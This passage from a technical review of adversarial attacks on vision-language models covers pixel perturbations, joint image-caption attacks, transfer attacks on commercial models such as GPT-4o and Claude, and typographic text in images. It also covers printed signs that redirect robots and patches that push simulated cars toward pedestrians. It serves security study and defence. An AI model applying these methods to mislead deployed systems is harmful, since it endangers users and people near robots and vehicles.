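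Attacking only the encoder took much less computation than attacking the whole model. Whole-model attacks used 44% to 47% of the memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics card, while encoder-only attacks used 13% to 16%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack needed about 100 seconds per picture, while more than 20 minutes of optimisation through the whole model produced no working picture. Schlarmann and Hein succeeded with whole-model attacks on a larger model, so the failure on Qwen2.5-VL may be due to the settings rather than the method.

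Mei and colleagues used a much smaller perturbation budget, 2/255, and tried to make better use of it. They argue that pushing a picture away from its original embedding tends to destroy only a few of its visual attributes. For instance, the attack might change the apparent colour of a dog but not its shape, so the model answers a question about colour wrongly but still identifies the animal as a dog.

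Their method therefore adds a destination. It sorts the embeddings of a set of unrelated pictures into clusters, averages each cluster, and picks the average least like the victim's picture. Let $v_j$ be the original embedding of region $j$ in the picture, $v'_j$ its embedding after the change, and $p_j$ the corresponding part of the chosen average. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\big[\lambda\cos(v'_j,p_j)-\cos(v'_j,v_j)\big]$$

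The weight $w_j$ is larger for regions that the encoder attends to more. Mei and colleagues found that models still work fairly well with half of the regions hidden, so an attack that treats all regions equally wastes much of its effort. Attention shifts as the attack changes the picture, so the method recalculates the weights partway through. On average, it reduced scores on captioning and question answering by 75.1%.

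Mei and colleagues found an earlier encoder attack ineffective. It changed only the encoder's summary vector, which CLIP compares with text. The result is unsurprising because models such as LLaVA discard that vector and pass the language model the vectors for separate image regions.

### Changing the picture and the text together

Someone who uploads a captioned picture to a search engine controls both the picture and the caption. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied this case in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They limited the attack to a perturbation of 2/255 on the picture, ten steps of PGD, and one changed word in the caption.

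Changes made separately to a picture and its caption can cancel out. If the perturbation moves a picture of a dog towards the embedding of "cat", and the word change turns "dog" into "cat" in the caption, the two match again. Zhang and colleagues give a real example in which altering only the picture fooled a model, but independently altering the text as well made the attack fail.

Their method, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because words offer few options, and then fits the picture to the altered text. If $x'$ is the altered picture, $t'$ the altered caption and $D$ a measure of how far apart two embeddings are, the picture stage maximises

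$$D\big(g(x'),g(x)\big)+\alpha_2\,D\big(g(x'),h(t')\big)$$

Co-Attack alters the picture using a loss with two terms. The first pushes the picture's embedding away from its original position, and the second pushes it away from the embedding of the altered caption. When a CLIP-type model had to find the right captions for Flickr30k pictures, changing one word of the caption succeeded 19.6% of the time and changing the picture succeeded 56.2% of the time. Making both changes independently succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Co-Attack.

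Co-Attack did not always help. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ALBEF, a model with an extra encoder that combines picture and text. In the same kind of test on COCO, Co-Attack succeeded 58.8% of the time, slightly less than the 60.5% for independent changes. In another test, ALBEF had to judge whether a picture supports a statement. A picture-only attack aimed directly at the judgement succeeded 77.3% of the time and Co-Attack 79.3%, so changing a word as well added little.

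Pixels can change gradually, but a word has to be replaced outright. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how gradients can still guide the choice. The model represents the word at each position as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of that word. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ moves the 1, and changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

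If the derivative is 0.2 for "dog", 0.5 for "puppy" and 1.1 for "wolf", the estimated increase from replacing "dog" is 0.3 with "puppy" and 0.9 with "wolf". One forward and backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The estimates are rough because replacing a word is a large change, and the gradient is reliable only for small ones.

Finding a replacement word that changes a model's output is easier than finding one that also preserves the sentence's meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacement words to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech, they could make a film-review classifier misclassify only 2% of the sentences it had originally classified correctly. One successful attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review.

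Co-Attack uses a different method, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BERT-ATTACK*. This method hides each word in turn and measures how much the victim model's output changes, to find the words that matter most. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then generates replacements that fit the sentence. The method needs only the victim model's outputs, not its gradients.

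A replacement word that fits the sentence may still make the caption false. BERT could replace "dog" with "cat", for example, and a model that then ranked the picture lower would be correct. In tests on SNLI, a dataset whose longer sentences are photograph captions, the altered captions had an average similarity in meaning of only 0.55 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for long film reviews. Some of the word changes that Zhang and colleagues counted as successful attacks therefore probably produced false captions, to which the model responded correctly.

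Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the joint approach in *Set-level Guidance Attack*. A photograph usually has several valid captions, and a perturbation that moves it away from one may leave it close to another. Their attack alters about five captions $t'_i$ per picture, then moves the picture away from all of them at five different sizes $s$, by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\cos\big(h(t'_i),\,g(\mathrm{resize}_s(x'))\big)$$

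Finally, it alters the captions again to suit the new picture. On ALBEF, with the same budgets as Zhang and colleagues, this succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% for Co-Attack and 52.5% for changing only the picture. Each step takes more computation, because the encoder has to process the picture at every size.

Success rates from the two papers are not comparable. Lu and colleagues report 93.3% for Co-Attack on a CLIP-type model, while Zhang and colleagues report 73.8% for the same attack on the same model, with the same dataset and budgets. The papers probably count success differently. For instance, one may exclude pictures that the model already matched wrongly before the attack.

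*VLATTACK* (2023) also searches over images and text together. In tests on five models and six tasks, including captioning and question answering, it outperformed the single-input and joint attacks it was compared with.

### One perturbation for many pictures

Like CaptionFool's alteration, a universal perturbation works on many pictures, including ones the attacker has never used. With $n$ sample pictures, the attacker looks for a single pattern:

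$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)\quad\text{subject to }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance, that can mislead a model when added to many different images. An attacker could add it to every frame of a live video, where there is no time to run hundreds of steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each frame. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2024) describes one method for computing such a pattern, DO-UAP, which optimises it directly against models that match images with text.

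In a strictly linear model, every perturbation would be universal, because the gradient is the same for every picture. In a deep network the gradient varies, so a single pattern cannot be optimal for every picture. The linear example can illustrate this if its equal-sized weights are given signs that differ from picture to picture. If the pattern then moves 60% of the inputs in the right direction for a given picture and 40% in the wrong one, the net shift is a fifth of 4.7, or about 0.9. The attacker would need five times the budget, or 40/255, to restore the shift to 4.7.

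This helps explain why universal attacks tend to use larger budgets. Schlarmann and Hein contrast their own budget of 1/255 with the 16/255 or more used by a universal attack from the same year. Perturbations can also make a model write harmful text that it would otherwise refuse to produce.

### From open models to closed services

A successful attack with full access shows that a harmful picture exists within the perturbation budget, but not that someone without the weights could find one. A 100% success rate on OpenFlamingo is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a closed service. Lu and colleagues computed picture-only perturbations on ALBEF and tried them on TCL, which has the same architecture but different training. The success rate fell from 52.5% on ALBEF to 3.1% on TCL.

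The risk is greater if the service uses a public image encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), many attacks are based on the expectation that a perturbation which fools one encoder will also work on different VLMs. Zini and colleagues left testing this expectation to future work. Even a service that uses the same encoder may fine-tune it, or resize and compress each picture first, and a perturbation of one or two levels per pixel may not survive that.

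## Attacks on closed commercial models

An attacker without the weights of a commercial model such as GPT-4o has to transfer a perturbation from open surrogate models or use the model's answers to estimate which input changes help the attack. Most published attacks rely on transfer, because learning from the answers takes many queries.

### Why a perturbation transfers or fails to

A perturbation computed on one model works on another to the extent that their gradients agree. If $g_S$ is the surrogate's gradient and $g_T$ the victim's, a PGD step of size $\alpha$ changes the victim's loss by approximately

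$$\alpha\,\langle \mathrm{sgn}(g_S),\ g_T\rangle$$

In the earlier linear example, a perturbation of size 8/255 shifted the score by 4.7 with full access and by about 0.012 with random noise. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the victim's for 55% of the inputs, the shift is (0.55 − 0.45) × 4.7, or 0.47. This is a tenth of the shift with full access, but about 40 times the shift from noise.

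Two models' gradients tend to align when the models share an encoder or have learned similar features from similar web images. Companies rarely disclose their encoders, so outsiders usually can't tell which of these explains a successful transfer attack.

An attack transfers poorly when it overfits the surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 classifier with a budget of 16/255. A single step fooled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and a vision transformer 11.9% of the time. Ten smaller steps raised the ResNet-50 rate to 99.6% but lowered the transformer rate to 7.5%, so the extra steps mostly exploited features specific to the ResNet-50. Combining momentum with gradients from slightly altered copies of the image raised the transformer rate to 31.9%.

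Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, found similar overfitting in CLIP-type models. They computed perturbations on pictures with no clear content, such as random noise or the average of a dataset, and added them to ordinary photographs. These perturbations still fooled the CLIP surrogate, but they lost more of their effect than ordinary perturbations did on ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text differently.

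Models may also rely on different parts of the same picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compares the 20% of image patches that matter most to a CLIP encoder with the 20% that matter most to LLaVA. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.04/0.36, or 0.111, so the encoder's patches predicted LLaVA's no better than chance. The patches most relevant to the picture's caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223.

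Preprocessing is another obstacle, since resizing or splitting an image can misalign a perturbation with the patch grid it was computed for.

### The first targeted attacks

In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues developed the approach that most later attacks extend. They altered a picture so that its embedding in a surrogate model moved towards that of a target text, such as "a baseball player". In a second version, they generated a picture from the text and moved the first picture's embedding towards the generated picture's instead.

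*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) retested the second version. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it made the open model BLIP-2 describe the target 82.8% of the time. It never made GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 or Claude-3.5 do so, even at 16/255.

Two methods from 2025 are designed to reuse one computation for many attacks. AnyAttack, by Jiaming Zhang and colleagues, trains a generator network on unlabelled pictures so that it can turn any target picture into a perturbation without a new search. X-Transfer, by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, uses a large pool of surrogate encoders to search for a universal perturbation that works across models and tasks.

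Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested AnyAttack and X-Transfer on five commercial models. AnyAttack reached its target 2% to 7% of the time and X-Transfer at most 1%. X-Transfer's low success rate may reflect a faulty set-up, because the attack changed pixel values by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the stated budget of 16/255 allows at most 0.063.

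### Random cropping

M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues presented in 2025, made targeted attacks on commercial models much more successful. At each step it selects a random rectangle of the picture, enlarges it to the encoder's input size and moves its embedding towards the target's. Only the pixels inside the rectangle change. If $g_i$ is the image encoder of surrogate $i$, $z_i$ the target's embedding in that surrogate, and $r$ a random crop, the attacker maximises the average over crops of

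$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\cos\big(g_i(\mathrm{crop}_r(x+\delta)),\ z_i\big)$$

If the picture is 224 pixels wide and the crop is 160, enlarging the crop back to 224 pixels stretches everything in it by a factor of 1.4. A stripe 10 pixels wide becomes 14 pixels wide and starts at a different place on the encoder's grid. A pattern that works only at one size and position may help in one step and be useless in the next, so the patterns that build up over hundreds of steps are those that work at many sizes and positions. These are also more likely to survive a service's own resizing.

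Cropping also helps when models rely on different regions of the image. Every crop has to resemble the target by itself, so the attack depends less on which region the victim uses. Averaging over $S$ surrogates, usually three, similarly counters overfitting, because a pattern that exploits one encoder's quirks improves only one term in the average.

In tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, M-Attack reached its target on GPT-4o 47% of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255, compared with 0% for the older method of Zhao and colleagues. With a limit of 8/255, M-Attack did worse than the older method on each of six open models, succeeding 9.9% of the time on BLIP-2. Fitting the surrogate closely probably helps against open models, whose encoders are public, and hurts against a model whose encoder is unknown.

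### Matching parts of two pictures

FOA-Attack, by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues (2025), alters an image to match a target image in both its CLIP summary vector and the vectors of its separate patches. It includes the patches because the summary vector leaves out much of the detail that a language model receives from them.

Pairing patches by position would work badly, because the pitcher in the target picture may stand where the altered picture has only sky. FOA-Attack first groups similar patches in each picture and averages each group. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the groups, which is an optimal transport problem. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the group averages in the two pictures, the cost is

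$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of group $i$ assigned to group $j$, and every group must be fully assigned. Take two groups of equal size in each picture, with these costs:

| | Target: player | Target: grass |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture: monkey | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Altered picture: leaves | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Pairing the monkey with the player and the leaves with the grass gives an average mismatch of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, while the other pairing gives 0.85. The attacker keeps the pairing with the lower mismatch and changes the pixels to reduce it further, so the monkey's patches become more similar to the player's, wherever the two appear.

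Local matching seems to add little to random cropping. When Kwak and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 pictures, FOA-Attack scored 62% on GPT-4.1 and M-Attack scored 57%. On the other four commercial models, FOA-Attack scored between 1 percentage point lower and 3 points higher than M-Attack.

### Refinements from 2026

SAGA, a method by Kwak and colleagues, modifies M-Attack by taking crops from selected regions instead of from anywhere in the picture. It asks an open VLM to describe the picture and records which regions the model attends to. It then attacks 30 overlapping regions in turn, from small areas of high attention to larger ones. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, SAGA succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 36% for M-Attack.

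Kwak and colleagues credit attention for the gain, but their test suggests that attention accounts for only part of it. SAGA still succeeded 47.2% of the time with randomly chosen regions and 46.2% with the least-attended regions. Attention therefore explains about 5 points of the 16-point gain, and the rest must come from something else, perhaps the staged schedule.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* allows larger changes in regions relevant to the picture's caption. It is untargeted, and pushes the picture away from its caption, its original embedding and the patches that belong to each noun phrase. Its budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture, not a limit on each pixel. Every pixel value may change by 1.6 levels, and the attack distributes the remaining 6.4 levels per value in proportion to relevance, so a region with three times the average relevance can change by 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8 levels.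 This gives the method an advantage over attacks that keep every pixel within 8 levels.

Wang, Luo and colleagues match the target at several depths of the surrogate encoder, because two encoders may process a picture differently before reaching similar final embeddings. For an encoder with 12 layers, one part of the loss is

$$\sum_{l\in\{7,9,11\}}\Big[D(c_l,\hat c_l)+0.7\,D(p_l,\hat p_l)\Big]$$

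Here $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, $c_l$ is the summary vector at layer $l$, and $p_l$ is the average of that layer's patch vectors. A hat marks the target's values. The target is a mixture of five pictures generated from the target text, so the attack doesn't depend on the details of any one picture.

In practice, the pictures in the mixture have almost equal weights, although the paper describes it as giving more weight to those that fit the text best. The weights are proportional to $e^{c/5}$, where $c$ is the similarity of picture and text, so a picture with a similarity of 0.3 gets only 2% more weight than one with 0.2.

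Yu and colleagues try to remove the part of the gradient that exploits the surrogate's quirks. They estimate it by attacking a picture with almost no content, which gives a reference gradient $r$. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient, the corrected direction is

$$g-0.9\,\frac{\max(g\cdot r,\,0)}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

In a two-pixel example, $g$ is (3, 4) and $r$ is (2, 0). The fraction is 6/4, or 1.5, so the attacker subtracts 0.9 × 1.5 × (2, 0) and gets (0.3, 4), which removes 90% of the movement along $r$.

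For attacks computed on ALBEF, the correction raised the success rate for making a CLIP-type model retrieve the wrong caption from 56.9% to 70.1%. These attacks also change one word in the caption. Changing a word alone succeeded 29.6% of the time, so the altered picture doesn't account for all of the transfer.

### Estimating a direction from the answers

Without a surrogate, an attacker can add a random pattern $\eta$ to the picture and see whether the answer gets closer to the target. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the answer is from the target, one estimate of the gradient is

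$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\delta+\eta)-\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)}{\|\eta\|}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|}$$

If a random pattern lowers the loss, the attacker moves the image towards it, and otherwise away from it. This gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, because a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of typically about 1/388. Averaging $N$ estimates raises the similarity to about $\sqrt{N/150{,}528}$, so reaching 0.1 takes around 1,500 queries for a single step. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by starting from a transferred perturbation and using queries only to improve it.

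A universal perturbation would spread the work of an attack over many images. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, AAAI 2026) presents a query-based attack of this kind. It learns one pattern for all images and one change for all prompts, and trains the two to reinforce each other. On commercial models, its examples succeeded 41.3% of the time against Gemini-2.0, 37.9% against GPT-4o and 49.6% against Claude-3.5, compared with at most 2.4% for ordinary PGD.

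Fang, Fang and Wang made the examples on LLaVA and then transferred them to the commercial models, so these figures don't show that anyone can attack a commercial service through queries. Their loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives the target text, although they assume the attacker can't see output probabilities. The method also alters the prompt's embedding directly, but customers of a commercial service can only enter the prompt as text.

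### Results by model

The first table covers targeted attacks, which are meant to make the model describe something the attacker chose. The newer attack is the one by Wang, Luo and colleagues in the tests judged by GPT-4, and SAGA in those judged by gpt-oss-20b. All the tests in this table and the next come from papers published in 2026.

| Model | First released | Budget | Judge | M-Attack | Newer attack |
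|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 8/255 | GPT-4 | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 16/255 | GPT-4 | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 2024 | 8/255 | GPT-4 | 3% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 2024 | 16/255 | GPT-4 | 45% | 67% |
| Claude-3.5 | 2024 | 8/255 | GPT-4 | 1% | 3% |
| Claude-3.5 | 2024 | 16/255 | GPT-4 | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 16/255 | gpt-oss-20b | 57% | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2025 | 16/255 | gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 52% |
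| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 16/255 | gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2025 | 16/255 | gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 2025 | 16/255 | gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 35% |

The larger budget made a great difference, but the tests judged by GPT-4 also increased the number of steps at 16/255 from 100 to 300. These tests used only 100 images, so the 26% on Claude-3.5 is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 35%. The Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5 results are harder to reproduce because those names refer to model families, not specific versions.

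Untargeted attacks only have to make the description wrong:

| Model | First released | Budget | Test of success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 8/255 on average | VLM as judge | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2024 | 8/255 on average | VLM as judge | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8/255 on average | VLM as judge | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 8/255 | CLIP similarity | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 8/255 | CLIP similarity | 62.4% |
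| Claude-3.5 | 2024 | 8/255 | CLIP similarity | 67.7% |

The first three rows are for *Grounding-Driven Attack* and the others are for the method of Yu and colleagues. GPT-5.4, the only model here from 2026, was no harder to mislead than GPT-4o. In the targeted tests, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview resisted better than Gemini-2.5-Flash, and GPT-5 mini better than GPT-4.1. The models in each of these pairs differ in size as well as age, so the results don't establish that newer models are more robust.

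### How the scoring changes the result

Kwak and colleagues scored the same attacks in several ways. Their judge rated the similarity between the model's description and the target text from 0 to 1, and they varied the rating that counted as success. They also used M-Attack's keyword test, which counts how many of the target's keywords appear in the description. The table gives the results on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

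| Requirement for success | X-Transfer | AnyAttack | M-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 4% | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 36% | 52% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 23% | 37% |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 19% |
| A quarter of the keywords | 21% | 29% | 68% | 83% |
| Half of the keywords | 10% | 16% | 45% | 61% |
| All of the keywords | 0% | 1% | 12% | 22% |

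SAGA's success rate ranges from 19% to 83%, depending on the rule for counting a success. The loosest keyword test is the least informative, because even an ineffective attack can pass it. X-Transfer almost never made Gemini describe the target but still passed this test 21% of the time, presumably because common words such as "man" or "street" fit many pictures.

Scoring may also help explain why M-Attack did much worse in later tests than in the original paper, whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the later tests, it succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on GPT-4.1. The pictures, targets and judges may all have differed between the tests, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gap.

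The CLIP-similarity test that Yu and colleagues used is weaker still. An attack counts as a success when the similarity between the picture and the model's description falls below the average for unaltered pictures. If similarities are spread evenly around that average, about half of all unaltered pictures would also count as successes, so the 67.5% rate on GPT-4o is only about 17 points above the rate expected with no attack. The rate on BLIP-2, an open model, was just 10.5%, which is oddly far below half. Yu and colleagues may have applied a different threshold to open models.

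Untargeted and targeted success rates can also differ widely for the same pictures. At 16/255, M-Attack led Claude-3.5 to a wrong description 52% of the time but to the attacker's chosen description only 7% of the time. Even a description that matches the target may reveal the attack. In one example from Wang, Luo and colleagues, Claude-3.5 described a cat by a window, as the attacker wanted, but added that the picture looked like a glitchy, distorted digital rendering. A person reading that answer would have reason to suspect the picture, but software that only searches the text for "cat" would not flag it.

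### Why some attacks barely transfer

Transfer was weak in several other studies. Lu and colleagues' image-only perturbations succeeded 3.1% of the time when transferred from ALBEF to TCL. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) computed jailbreak images on more than 40 open VLMs and found that the images rarely worked on models not used to compute them.

Part of the explanation is that Lu and colleagues used a weaker attack, with one surrogate and a budget of 2/255, while the successful attacks on commercial models used three surrogates, random cropping and up to 16/255. The table for targeted attacks shows a similar difference within a single study, where M-Attack's result on GPT-4o fell from 47% to 4% with half the budget and a third of the steps.

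The attacker's aim probably matters as well. To change a caption, the attacker only has to make an image encoder represent a picture of a monkey, for example, as a baseball player, and encoders trained on similar captioned pictures represent baseball players in similar ways. A jailbreak, however, has to overcome the safety training of a particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their pictures through whole models to produce particular harmful replies, so the result depended on the language model as well as the encoder. This explanation fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who used perturbations computed on public encoders to obtain false captions from Microsoft's and Google's services.

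None of the tests in the tables required the model to produce an attacker's chosen sentence word for word. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo write "Please reset your password" for every picture at 4/255, but they had the model's weights. An attacker who can make a commercial model report a baseball player in a picture of a monkey may not be able to make it tell a user to reset their password.

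## Tests on whole systems: signs, patches, web pages and retrieval

An attacker who wants a particular response from a closed model may not need to compute a perturbation, because VLMs can read. Words on an object, a poster or a web page reach the model through its normal input, as do physical patterns and planted documents. Many of these are visible to people.

### When a written word overrides the picture

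In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. It probably works because web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, as with book covers and shop signs. CLIP therefore learns to move a picture's embedding towards the meaning of any words in it.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 real photographs. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object beside handwritten notes, using 206 words or phrases unrelated to the objects. As a control, the researchers digitally painted over each word, leaving the note blank. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

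| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with written word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (the encoder in LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
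| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 CLIP-type models, and larger notes reduced it further. The test may overstate the problem for generative models, because the question includes the written word as a possible answer. A model describing the scene freely might mention both a clock and a note reading "taxi".

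Training data made a large difference. With the same type of encoder, a model trained on an unfiltered web dataset scored 88.7% on the attacked photographs, while one trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. CLIP probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of their captions, so the filter would favour examples that teach a model to rely on text in images. Developers use such filters to remove mismatched captions, which also removes crude poison, but the filters may weaken resistance to typographic attacks.

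The three LLaVA models share an encoder, yet the largest lost far less accuracy than the others. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can partly make up for a vulnerable encoder. They also gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the attack better, but found no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance fell.

*Dyslexify* (2025) presents a defence that switches off the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass information about written words to its summary vector. This suits a classifier that doesn't need to recognise text. It may not help LLaVA, which doesn't use that vector.

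A website could also look for the same suspicious text on many uploaded pictures. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, showed how to avoid this check by putting a different text on each picture. Matching texts to pictures by their CLIP similarity improved attack success against CLIP by 21% over random assignment.

### Signs that give orders

Some robots and vehicles use a VLM to write a plan in words, which other software carries out. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with readable signs. In one test, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed". After the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours, the system drove on.

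The attack searches for wording, colours, size and placement that work across several pictures of a scene, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will record. The attacker must know the system prompt, but otherwise needs only the model's outputs. In simulation, the highest success rates were 72.8% for a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, 81.8% for the driving system and 95.5% for a drone tracking objects. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest was at least 87%. These are all best results, so the averages would be lower.

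Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested 20 printed messages on robots that sort objects. Some messages redefined the task, and others claimed to come from someone in authority. The researchers compared three defences:

| Defence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Warning the model in its prompt | 75% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Two-stage verification | 85% to 100% |
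| Masking text before the model receives the picture | 100% |

Masking works so well because it removes all text from the robot's view, including any text the robot needs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates this drawback with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. When a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, the arm moved the toy despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around".

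The paper's defence filters out text that is irrelevant to the task, and it handled both cases correctly. Masking would have fixed the second case but hidden the warning in the first. However, because the filter tests only for relevance, an attacker could still get a false warning about wet paint past it.

### Patches that work from many viewpoints

A printed patch usually has no limit on how much it changes each pixel, only on how much area it covers. It doesn't have to be invisible, but it must work after a camera has photographed it from a distance, at an angle and in changing light. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation, which Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. If $p$ is the patch, $T_k$ a random change of viewpoint or lighting, and $x\oplus T_k(p)$ the scene with the changed patch in it, the attacker minimises

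$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x\oplus T_k(p),\,t),\,y^*\big)$$

Suppose one pattern lowers the loss by 5 from one viewpoint and by 0 from four others, while a second pattern lowers it by 2 from all five. The average reductions are 1 and 2, so the search selects the second pattern. M-Attack's random crops work in a similar way.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches on three driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. One patch filled a one-square-metre advertising panel at a bus shelter and was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing. The other, on a highway billboard, was meant to make the car turn into a concrete barrier. They estimated search directions from the model's answers, which by their count took about 6,000 queries per patch.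 If they tested every candidate under five random changes, as they describe, the total would be 30,000 per patch.

The table gives the share of video frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action, and the share of crossing frames in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe action, no patch | Unsafe action, crossing patch | Unsafe action, highway patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
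|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. A monitor that only checks whether the model mentions the pedestrian would therefore miss some dangerous decisions.

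The patches worked best from 10 to 25 metres away, the range at which a car has to decide whether to brake. Beyond 30 metres, they were too small in the picture. The search randomly varied only brightness, contrast and shifts of up to five pixels, so one that also varied distance and angle might produce a stronger patch.

Comparing the car's decisions over several frames to filter out brief errors would not have helped much. The models made the unsafe recommendation for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, too long for a vote over three to five frames to correct. The length of these failures in seconds is less certain. Fernandez and colleagues report frames half a second apart and a billboard visible from 80 metres. A car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, enough for only about seven frames, yet LeapVAD's average on the highway was 7.8.

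Successive frames show the same patch, so they don't provide independent evidence. A lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light, could still detect the pedestrian, but the study tested only camera-based models. It also didn't compare the patch with an ordinary advertisement on the same panel, so it can't show how much of the error came from the computed pattern.

### Patches against robot arms

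Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn a camera picture and an instruction directly into robot movements. A wrong movement changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up. Most attacks on these models use OpenVLA, an open model, and LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects on a table.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that an attacker can watch only the beginning of a task and must then leave one fixed patch in view. The method puts the patch where the model's attention is strongest. For each early frame $t$, let $d_{n,t}$ be how far the patch shifts the model's attention for an object $n$ named in the instruction. Let $a_t$ be the direction of the arm's movement, and $u$ the direction that would bend its path most sharply. The attacker maximises

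$$\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_n d_{n,t}^2+12\cos(a_t,u)\Big]$$

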